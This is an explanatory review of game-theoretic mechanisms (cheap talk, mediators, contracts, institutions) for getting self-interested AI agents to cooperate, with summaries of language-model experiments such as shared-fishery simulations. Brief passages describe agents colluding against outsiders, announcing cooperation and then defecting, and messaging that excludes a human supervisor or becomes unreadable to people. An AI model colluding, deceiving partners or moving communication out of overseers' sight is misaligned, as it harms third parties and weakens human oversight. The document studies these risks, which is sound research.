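# Governing self-interested AI agents that can communicate freely: talk, mediators, contracts and rules

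## Why do self-interested agents fail to cooperate, and what can be changed?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, usually on behalf of a person or a firm. Agents that serve different people will often meet, in a market or on a shared road, and their goals will only partly overlap. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, calls some of these situations social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all of them are worse off if none cooperates. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an automated assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. If every assistant did this, the restaurants would appear fully booked but be half empty. Making every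 agent faithful to its own user does not remove the problem, because each assistant is already doing what its user would like.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma has two players, A and B, who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

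| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does one point better by defecting, whatever B does. The table is symmetric, so the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

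Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. An action $a$ strictly dominates another action $a'$ for player $i$ if $u_i(a, a_{-i}) > u_i(a', a_{-i})$ for every combination $a_{-i}$ of the other players' actions, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. Randomising does not help. If A cooperates with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, A's expected payoff is $2q + 1 - p$. A controls only $p$, and raising $p$ always lowers A's expected payoff.

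Most games have no dominant action, and for those the usual tool is the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no agent gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but its outcome may still be bad for the agents. We can find the equilibria here by checking each cell of the payoff table. If both players cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches drops from 1 to 0, so neither switches. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

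Some decision theorists object that this argument holds B's choice fixed while A deliberates, a step they reject when the players are near-copies of each other. A might reason that B, running on the same model, will choose whatever A chooses, which leaves only the outcomes 2 and 1 to compare. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents may often be in this position. But cooperating for this reason requires agents to be alike and to reason this way, and current language models almost always defect when they play the bare game once.

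A player may also defect out of distrust rather than greed. In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues use, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who either shares the returns or keeps them. If the recipient shares, the investor does better by investing (10 points against 6). But the recipient always does better by keeping the returns, getting 20 points instead of 10 if the investor invests and 4 instead of 2 if not. An investor who expects this holds back, and both finish with 4 points when they could have had 10. A reliable guarantee that the recipient will share would be enough to solve this problem, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both players need restraining.

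The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of $n$ players has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, which lies between 1 and $n$, and divided equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. With three players and $\alpha = 1.5$, each contributed unit returns half a unit to every player, so the group gains half a unit overall but the contributor loses half a unit. Each player ends with 1.5 if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does. If only one player free-rides, that player ends with 2 and the other two with 1 each. Free-riding is again dominant, because a contributor gets back only $\alpha/n$ of the unit contributed, which is less than 1. Wikipedia and open-source software have roughly this structure. Retaliation is also less targeted than between two players, because a member who stops contributing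 to punish a free-rider hurts the other contributors too.

### From cooperative AI to multi-agent risks

Researchers have run computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma since around 1980, but the attempt to make cooperation its own field of AI research is more recent. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that machine learning had relied too heavily on games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and neither can benefit from cooperating. They roughly estimated that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Yet the vast majority of the 144 distinct games with two players and two options each contain some common interest.

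They distinguished "vertical" coordination, in which one machine has to do what one human wants, from "horizontal" coordination among several parties whose interests all count. Cooperative AI was to work on the horizontal kind. They named four capabilities it needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions.

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures in groups of agents by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

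- Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In one of their experiments, two models had learned the driving conventions of different countries, the United States and India, for making way for emergency vehicles. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.
- Conflict is failure among agents whose goals partly differ. The term is broad: it covers any outcome that some agent could improve on without making another worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counts, though nobody fights.
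- Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when sellers jointly keep prices high at the buyers' expense.

The paper predicts that miscoordination will ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. It does not predict this for conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' objectives and may get worse as agents become more capable. That seems right for the dilemmas above, since a more capable player of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma would only see sooner that defecting is its best move.

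### What a designer can change

One approach is to change the agents rather than the game, by instructing them to be public-spirited or training them on moral decisions. This has some support. For example, reinforcement-learning agents with a built-in dislike of inequality cooperate more in some dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues object that the approach depends on every user and every company choosing to apply it. Competition also discourages it, because an agent that cooperates with defectors loses its users when people switch to whichever agent earns most. A designer who does not control the other agents cannot rely on them to be public-spirited, so the remaining option is to change the conditions under which the agents interact. Four such changes have received most of the attention.

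**Talk.** The smallest change is to let agents exchange messages before they act. Ordinary messages are called cheap talk because they bind nobody and do not change the payoffs. They can be enough when the agents' interests mostly agree. In the stag hunt, as Dafoe and colleagues set it out, two hunters get 1 point each if both go for the stag and nothing if both settle for hare, while a hunter who goes for the stag alone loses 1.2. A hunter who announces "stag" is believable, because once the partner believes it, the speaker does best by following through. Talk is less reliable in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one announces that she will drive straight on, the other may pretend not to have heard. The prisoner's dilemma is harder still, because if A promises to cooperate and B believes it and cooperates too, A gets 3 by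 breaking the promise and only 2 by keeping it. Defection stays dominant, which is why Tewolde and colleagues leave cheap talk off their list of mechanisms that can resolve a social dilemma. Their conclusion applies to agents that care only about their payoffs and calculate correctly, and whether real AI agents behave like that after talking is an empirical question.

Communication is unrestricted when agents can write what they like, at any length, to whichever agents they choose, with no guarantee that any of it is true. A designer can restrict each of these freedoms separately, by allowing only a fixed menu of signals, capping the number of words, sending every message to the whole group, or having a third party verify claims. Agents that choose who receives their messages can exclude others, including a human supervisor, unless someone keeps a readable log. Dafoe and colleagues list limits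 that remain even when nobody imposes any, namely bandwidth, delay and the need for common ground, meaning enough shared background for one agent to interpret another's message. They also warn that machines may develop a language that people find hard to interpret, in which case even a complete log would be of little use to a human reader.

**Mediators.** A mediator is a trusted third party that either advises agents or acts for them. An advising mediator privately recommends an action to each agent, who may ignore it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this works no better than talk. An acting mediator chooses the action for every agent that delegates to it, much as a navigation system chooses the route for drivers who let it. It can cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone, so delegating does not expose anyone to exploitation.

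**Contracts.** A contract is an enforced agreement that transfers payoff between agents depending on what they do. Suppose that a defector must pay 2 points to a partner who cooperated. An agent now gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever its partner does, so cooperation is the dominant action. This requires someone to enforce the payment, and the agents must have something transferable to pay with.

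An **institution** is a standing set of rules under which agents interact, with some way of monitoring and enforcing them. Institutions range from informal norms, backed by disapproval, to legal systems. They may work through reputation, a record of past conduct that later partners can see, or through sanctions, penalties for breaking a rule or failing to cooperate. Reputation works only if agents expect future interactions. If partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma answer one defection by defecting ever after, the defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 in each later round, so it should expect to end up worse off if the game is likely to continue. Punishing others can also leave the punisher worse off, which gives each agent a reason to leave it to somebody else.

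The four overlap in practice. Agents may have to talk to agree on a contract, and they need an institution to enforce it, since otherwise the contract is only a promise.

### What the experiments measure

Researchers have tested these ideas on two kinds of agent. Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error to do whatever earns reward. When they learn independently in one-shot dilemmas, they tend to settle on defection. Researchers have to build them for a particular mechanism, so it is hard to say what would count as the same agent under a different one. Agents built on large language models read the rules in plain English and can play any game that can be described to them, which makes comparing mechanisms easier. Results from one kind of agent do not automatically carry over to the other. Reinforcement-learning agents have methods for learning to influence or reward each other,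 but in February 2025 Hammond and colleagues saw no real transfer of these methods to language-model agents.

Experiments in which language models play games are run mostly through prompts. Tewolde and colleagues tell the model that it is playing a decision-making game with another player and that its objective is to maximise its total points. They call the actions A0 and A1, don't mention cooperation, and list the points for each combination. Most of the models reason step by step and then give a percentage for each action. A program draws the move from those percentages because language models are poor at acting randomly. In repeated games, the researchers add a record of recent rounds to the next prompt. The neutral labels should keep a model from reciting a memorised strategy, but models sometimes still recognise the game. In one reprinted response, Google's Gemini 3 Flash identifies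 "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" and derives the formula $2q + 1 - p$ before it defects. The results may therefore partly reflect what models already know about textbook games.

Role descriptions are a bigger worry. Many simulations give each agent a persona, such as a mayor or a fisherman, and then treat its behavior as a response to incentives. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested this assumption in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*. Their game has four players (an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen) with two options each, which gives 16 possible outcomes. They wrote 53 scenarios, including 41 in which joint environmental action, which they call the Green Transition, is a Nash equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium is a "tragedy" in which the industrialist pollutes and nobody resists. They varied whether the agents received a persona and whether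 they saw the full payoff table, and ran each combination five times on four small open models. The agents chose separately and exchanged no messages.

With personas, every model stayed at or near zero in the tragedy scenarios, even with the payoffs in plain view. Without personas the results split, as the percentages of runs that ended in a Nash equilibrium show:

| Model (no persona) | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs visible | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs visible |
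|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 52.7 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.1 | 16.6 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 93.2 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0 | 50.2 | 0 |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the two Qwen models follow payoffs once the persona is removed and the payoff table is visible. The results fit this conclusion in the tragedy scenarios but fit poorly in the green ones. The green outcome is itself an equilibrium in those scenarios, so agents following the payoffs could have reached a stable outcome, but the larger Qwen model missed equilibrium in five of six runs. Perhaps a table of 16 outcomes was too much for it to handle, as Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge is possible. The instruction to act strategically, which replaced the persona, may instead have nudged it towards selfish-looking moves regardless of the payoffs.

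The study includes only 12 tragedy scenarios, which are its most important cases, and it tests no model above 32 billion parameters and only a single round of play. Its main finding, that the wording of a persona can change the outcome, does not depend on the exact rates. Seven wordings of the personas, with the payoffs unchanged, produced more than two different outcomes per scenario on average and as many as five. When role-playing agents cooperate after talking or signing a contract, the roles may therefore explain part of the result. Rerunning the experiment without the roles would test this.

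## Does letting agents talk freely make them cooperate?

Letting agents talk is the easiest change a designer can make, since language-model agents already read and write messages and nobody has to enforce anything. What talk can achieve depends partly on whether agents tell each other what they know or what they are going to do. Game theorists treat these two cases separately.

### Telling others what you know

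*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of the first case. Suppose an agent has a job that needs $\theta$ hours of computing time, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and only the agent knows it. A scheduler wants to grant exactly $\theta$ hours. The agent wants a little more, $\theta + b$, so $b$ measures how far their interests differ.

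The agent cannot credibly report the exact figure. If the scheduler took every report at face value, the agent would add $b$ to it, and if the scheduler subtracted $b$, the agent would add $2b$. A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the agent says only "short" for needs below some cutoff $x$ and "long" for needs above it. The scheduler then grants the midpoint of the range, which is $x/2$ or $(1+x)/2$. For honesty to pay on both sides of the cutoff, an agent whose need is exactly $x$ must be indifferent between the two grants, so its preferred amount has to lie halfway between them:

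$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right), \quad \text{which gives} \quad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 hours, and honest reporting can support at most these two categories. With a bias of 0.01, it can support up to seven. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and the scheduler learns nothing from any message. As interests diverge, messages therefore become vaguer and eventually useless.

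Talk may do nothing even between agents with identical interests. If one agent ignores all messages, the other may as well send random ones, and if the messages are random, the first is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. So theory can show that talk might help in a given game, but cannot guarantee that it will. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) showed that conversation can achieve more over many messages than with a single one, even when only one side has private information.

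### Promising what you will do

A hunter who announces "stag" in a stag hunt is believable because she does best by following through if her partner believes her. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this is not always enough. In his example, each player picks a safe action or a risky one:

| | B plays safe | B plays risky |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays safe** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **A plays risky** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

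Both players playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is both taking the risk, which both prefer. Taking the risk is the better choice only if the partner is more than 7/8 likely to take it too, so a player would welcome some reassurance. But even if A intends to play safe, A wants B to take the risk, because a safe player gets 8 if the partner takes the risk and 7 otherwise. A will therefore promise to take the risk whether or not A means it, so B learns nothing from the promise. The problem does not arise in a stag hunt where a hare hunter gets the same whatever the partner does, because a hunter going for hare gains nothing by announcing "stag".

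Experiments with people partly support Aumann. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had people play simple two-player coordination games. Players settled on the worse equilibrium when nobody could send messages, and messages moved play towards the better one. But agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred one of their opponent's choices to the other, as they do in Aumann's game.

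A promise to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has the same defect, because each player wants the other to cooperate and will say whatever brings that about. Defection is also the dominant strategy, so a player who fully believed the promise would still have no reason to cooperate. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a player who learns her partner's plans may want to change her own.

Repeating the game gives talk something to do. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, use a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 37 and leaves the other with nothing. After every round the game continues with probability 0.8, so it lasts five rounds on average. Suppose each player either always defects or plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting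 for good. The expected totals are:

| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 150, 150 | 68, 105 |
| **A always defects** | 105, 68 | 85, 85 |

These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium as long as the game continues with probability 0.35 or more. Constant defection is also an equilibrium. Grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks there is more than about a 27% chance that the partner is playing it too, so a message that raises this estimate can lead the pair to cooperate. Aumann's objection still applies, because a player who plans to defect gets 105 instead of 85 if the partner believes its promise to cooperate. Whether talk works depends on whether players believe such promises anyway.

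### What happens when people talk

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 effect sizes from experiments with people going back to the late 1950s and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). If cooperation is roughly normally distributed, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of the people who could not. The effect was stronger in larger groups, and it did not differ significantly between talking beforehand and talking during a repeated game. It was much larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21) than for written messages (d = 0.46). AI agents write to each other, so the lower figure is the fairer comparison.

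One explanation is that discussion leads people to make commitments and then honour them. Anwar and Georgalos trace this finding to social psychology experiments in which groups discussed the dilemma before choosing. An agent that cares only about its payoff has no such reason to keep its word, though a language model might learn to do so from human writing.

The evidence from humans is mixed. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2010), strangers could make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not make efficient play more common, and some made it less common. Cooperation fell when people could publicly commit to an action, which surprised the experimenters.

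### Language models sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with language models. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately and simultaneously choose how much to catch. The simulation then reveals what everyone took, and the agents discuss it freely in ordinary language. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. Starting with a full lake, the agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, have the same mathematics.

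Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models from that period, five times in each scenario. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with the resource lasting the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. The figure was 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4-turbo, 20% for Qwen-110B and 6.7% for GPT-4. Most of the others used up the resource within about a month. Because harvesting comes before discussion, free talk could not help groups that emptied the lake in the first month.

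The researchers tested the effect of talk by removing the discussion phase for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. The agents then overused the resource by 22%. In runs with discussion, most conversations settled on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. GPT-4-turbo classified, on average, 54% of the agents' remarks as negotiation, 45% as sharing information, and 1% as excuses or attempts to punish someone. Agents that had taken too much usually avoided the subject.

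It is less clear that discussion resolved a conflict of interest. Even a selfish agent wants the fish to last if the others will allow it, so part of the failure may be miscalculation. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch outside any group, the models picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most that every agent could catch without shrinking the stock, lengthened survival by four months on average. Discussion may therefore have worked partly by helping agents with the arithmetic.

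A real conflict of interest damaged cooperation more. After four GPT-4o agents had played for three months, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and catches became much less equal. In one of the better runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less. Talking was their only way to restrain it, but researchers have since added punishment and rules the agents make themselves to games of this kind.

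Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setup in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They confirmed that large models can sustain the fishery, while smaller ones fail unless they get the extra sentence. They did not set out to repeat the comparison with and without discussion, so the 22% figure still comes only from the original experiment. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave similarly. However, catches are public, so the weaker agents may have copied the others' catches rather than responded to the discussion.

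### 19,200 pairs of small models

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) used simpler games and many more of them. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, snowdrift (which has the structure of chicken) and harmony, in which cooperating is the dominant action, so there is no dilemma. Each game came in six framings, such as business, environmental or team. In half the pairs, each agent wrote a one-sentence message before every round, and both agents saw the messages before either acted. There were 100 pairs for each combination of model, game and framing, with and without messages, for a total of 19,200.

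The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next, which fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 became significantly steadier, 5 became less steady, and 20 showed no clear change. Joint cooperation also rose. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents cooperated in 42% of rounds without messages and in 72% with them.

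The agents did not know when the game would end, so the theory allows cooperation as an equilibrium. But the results for individual models suggest a different explanation for much of the effect. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, no messages | Prisoner's dilemma, messages | Harmony, no messages | Harmony, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.7 | 90.5 | 50.1 | 94.4 |
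| Granite 3.3 8B | 48.3 | 75.6 | 53.2 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.8 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 79.8 | 85.5 | 86.2 |

Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents across all games changed their action at every opportunity. Chance cannot explain this, because an agent that cooperates with a fixed probability $p$ in each round switches with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. Strategy cannot easily explain it either, because both models did the same in the harmony game, where every defection loses the defector points. Lorè and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may tend to avoid repeating whatever they last wrote. For these two models, the main effect of messages was to stop this alternation, and cooperation rose about as much in games without a dilemma as in games with one.

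The results for Gemma and Falcon are more informative. When these models could send messages, they cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the prisoner's dilemma and less than 1 point more in harmony, where they had less room to improve. The 10-point gain is modest, but it is harder to attribute to an erratic baseline.

The researchers also tested whether the content of messages mattered by replaying recorded games, changing only the latest message, and calculating how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. A few irrelevant statements ("The sky is blue", "Seven is odd") lowered it by 7.4 points when the prompt labelled them as unrelated text, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. Qwen therefore responded to both the content and the apparent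 source. For Falcon, the irrelevant text lowered switching about as much as the real message did (4.8 points against 4.4). So at least some of the steadiness that comes with talk is not the result of reaching an agreement.

### People talking to a language model

Anwar and Georgalos tested a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with human partners. The 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs given earlier. One group played the model without chat, a second chatted with it before the first round of each game, and a third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group played another person and chatted before every round. The model started each game with no memory of earlier ones, and participants knew whether they were playing the model or a person.

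Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with a single chat at the start, and 85% with a chat before every round, so one chat raised cooperation about as much as repeated chats. Given the same chances to chat, participants who played another person cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who played the model, although this gap had faded by the last three games.

Almost all of the change came from the people. Without chat, GPT-5.2 still cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games. Its human partners did so in only 50–65% of those games, and Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of them followed a strategy of always defecting. That strategy almost disappeared once people could chat. This fits a reading of the repeated game as a stag hunt, in which players need a reason to expect cooperation, which they can get from talking. Further chat probably added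 so little because the model rarely defected first, so there were few broken agreements to repair.

Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, which was more honest than the theory requires. When a partner defected, however, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time, which was less often than the theory requires.

These comparisons are flawed because people chatted with the model in Lancaster, while the sessions without chat and those with a human partner took place in Birmingham. The researchers had run out of participants in Lancaster, but they consider the two student populations comparable, and a change of city seems unlikely to produce a 35-point gap. The larger limitation is that the experiment measures how talk affects people who face a dependable partner, so the results may not apply to two agents that each have reason to doubt the other.

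### Talk among strangers

Agents in an open market may rarely meet the same partner twice. Evolutionary game theory can study this by having simple strategies compete in a large population where players copy whoever is doing well. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) adds one signal to such a model. Before each game, a player either announces an intention to cooperate or stays silent. A strategy specifies whether to make the announcement, whether to cooperate with a partner who made it, and whether to cooperate with a partner who stayed silent, which gives eight strategies. Six of them incur a "reasoning cost" because they involve reacting to signals or acting against one's own signal. The two exceptions are to announce and always cooperate, and to stay silent and always defect.

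When any player can meet any other, defectors take over under most conditions, even if players can signal. On a lattice, players deal only with their neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters. There, conditional cooperators, who announce and then cooperate only with others who announced, can invade groups of defectors. Unconditional cooperators then replace them because they don't lose payoff to reasoning. Next, players who stay silent and cooperate only with the silent move in and exploit the announcers. Plain defectors displace these silent players and the cycle restarts, with cooperation surviving but no strategy winning permanently.

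This works only if the dilemma is mild and the reasoning cost is low. Song, Ogbo and colleagues measure the dilemma's severity as $r = c/(b-c)$, where $c$ is what an agent gives up by cooperating and $b$ is what its partner gains. Cooperation stays high up to about $r = 0.3$, where $b$ is more than four times $c$, and up to a reasoning cost of about 0.25. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, $b$ is only twice $c$, so $r = 1$, far outside that range.

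Deception does the most harm at intermediate reasoning costs. With $r = 0.2$ and a reasoning cost of about 0.1, players who announce cooperation and then defect exploit the conditional cooperators, and cooperation drops sharply. At a cost of 0.18, players no longer gain from lying, and cooperation recovers. Above about 0.25, cooperation collapses completely.

Cooperation also depends on the shape of the network. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, ran the same signalling game on lattices and other structures, and let players occasionally switch to a random strategy. On lattices, small-world networks and random networks, cooperation peaked when players switched in roughly one update in a thousand, which was often enough to break up settled blocks of defectors. In a population where everyone meets everyone, cooperation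 failed without random switching and barely rose with it. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, cooperation was nearly perfect without random switching, and adding it only reduced cooperation.

These players have a single signal and cannot explain, bargain or remember, so the numbers do not carry over to language models, but the dependence on who interacts with whom may well do so. A marketplace that pairs agents at random resembles the case where talk failed, while a fixed set of trading partners is closer to the lattice.

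### Why the results differ

The first reason is the game, particularly what goes wrong when nobody talks. GovSim's agents often could not work out a sustainable catch, two of the small models alternated for no good reason, and people doubted a partner that was going to cooperate anyway. Talk can fix all these problems without changing anyone's best reply. Cooperation is harder to achieve through talk when agents understand the game and still gain by defecting, as the selfish newcomer in the fishery did.

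Repeating the game also helps talk produce cooperation, and every experiment with language models described above uses a repeated game. None of them has two language-model agents talk before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where talk should, in theory, help least. Anwar and Georgalos cite Niszczota and colleagues (2025), who found that communication also increases people's cooperation with language models in one-shot games, but this result again concerns the people's behaviour. According to Song, Ogbo and colleagues, talk between people initially increases cooperation in one-shot games, but the effect decays over time.

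Model size matters, but its effect is hard to separate from other factors. In GovSim, larger models generally did better, and a model's average survival time correlated strongly with its ability to work out the sustainable catch from its own guess about what the others would take ($R^2 = 0.82$). Agents that cannot do this have little useful to tell each other. Lorè and colleagues tested only small models, so it is unclear whether larger ones would gain as much. They might gain less if they already cooperate in repeated games as readily as GPT-5.2 did.

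Framing can reverse the effect. All five cases in which messages made play less steady came from social or team framings: Falcon in snowdrift and harmony, and Gemma in harmony and twice in the stag hunt. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied framing directly in GovSim with four later models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They left the discussion phase unchanged and added a few lines to each agent's instructions describing how the agents regarded, trusted or listened to one another. In groups of three, agents with wholly positive relations managed the resource clearly better than agents with wholly negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

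However, telling agents that their relations were positive did not reliably produce better results than not mentioning relations. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 hardly changed, Llama did substantially better in several setups, and the other two models did better in some and worse in others. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral produced different results from not mentioning relations. A few lines of instructions can therefore determine whether a group keeps its resource, even when the freedom to talk is the same, so researchers need to vary those lines before they credit talk with the outcome.

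## What can a mediator do that talk among the agents cannot?

When two agents talk directly, both hear everything that is said, and each can still break its promises. A trusted mediator that advises the agents can tell each one something the other does not know. A mediator that acts for them leaves them no chance to go back on their word, but delegation also gives it real power over the outcome.

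### Private advice

The game of chicken shows what advice can add. Suppose the two drivers have these payoffs:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a third in which both randomise. If B swerves with probability $p$, A expects $6p + 2(1-p)$ points from swerving and $7p$ from going straight. These are equal at $p = 2/3$, where each driver expects 14/3, or about 4.67 points, and the drivers crash one time in nine.

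Now suppose an adviser picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. If both obey, each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 points. Neither has to obey, but each does best by obeying if the other does. A driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve, so obeying gives 7 and swerving gives 6. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told either, so obeying gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and going straight gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

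Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 under the name correlated equilibrium. A probability distribution $\mu$ over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every action $a_i$ that the adviser might recommend and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0.$$

Given what a player can infer from its own recommendation, no other action does better on average than the recommended one. Every Nash equilibrium also meets this condition, but in that case a player can infer nothing from its recommendation about what the others will do.

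The gain in chicken depends on the advice being private. If the adviser announced "both swerve" publicly, each driver would expect the other to swerve and could gain a point by going straight. Public announcements can only select among equilibria that the drivers could already play. A fair coin that decides who swerves gives each driver 4.5, which is less than they get by randomising separately. No public scheme can bring the pair's combined payoff above 9.33, whereas private advice brings it to 10. The adviser could reach 10.5 by recommending "both swerve" half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. A driver told to swerve is then indifferent between obeying and going straight, so the adviser cannot recommend "both swerve" any more often.

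The same inequality shows why advice is useless in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the adviser sometimes recommends cooperation to A. A would gain 1 point by defecting instead, whatever B does, so the sum above equals minus the probability of that recommendation. The sum cannot be negative, so the probability must be zero. Likewise, in any game, an adviser whose advice players have reason to follow can never recommend a strictly dominated action.

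### Replacing the adviser with talk

If agents have no adviser that they all trust, they can sometimes do an adviser's job themselves. An adviser only draws random outcomes, keeps secrets and combines private information.

The simplest case is a fair coin flip. Both drivers name 0 or 1 at the same moment. If the numbers match, A goes straight and B swerves; otherwise they do the reverse. A driver who picks at random makes both results equally likely, whatever the other picks, so neither can bias the result alone. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. The messages must be simultaneous, because a driver who spoke second could choose the result.

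Both drivers see the lottery's outcome, so the lottery can only replace public announcements. For both drivers to get 5 points, each has to learn its own instruction without learning the other's. Two agents exchanging ordinary messages can't arrange this, because they share the same transcript and have to play some equilibrium of the original game once they stop talking.

Larger groups can do more, because two members can exchange messages that a third does not hear. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) reviews the early results. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four or more players without private information can reproduce what any adviser achieves. Combining his work with a mechanism Françoise Forges published in 1990 extends this to players with private information. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) showed that cryptography can replace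 the adviser for two players without private information.

These results cover one player deviating alone, but software agents may also collude or malfunction. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Abraham, Dolev and colleagues considered groups where up to $k$ agents collude to raise their payoffs and up to $t$ others have goals that nobody anticipated. Agents with unanticipated goals need not be malicious. For example, users of the file-sharing network Gnutella gained nothing by sharing, and almost 70% shared no files, yet the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

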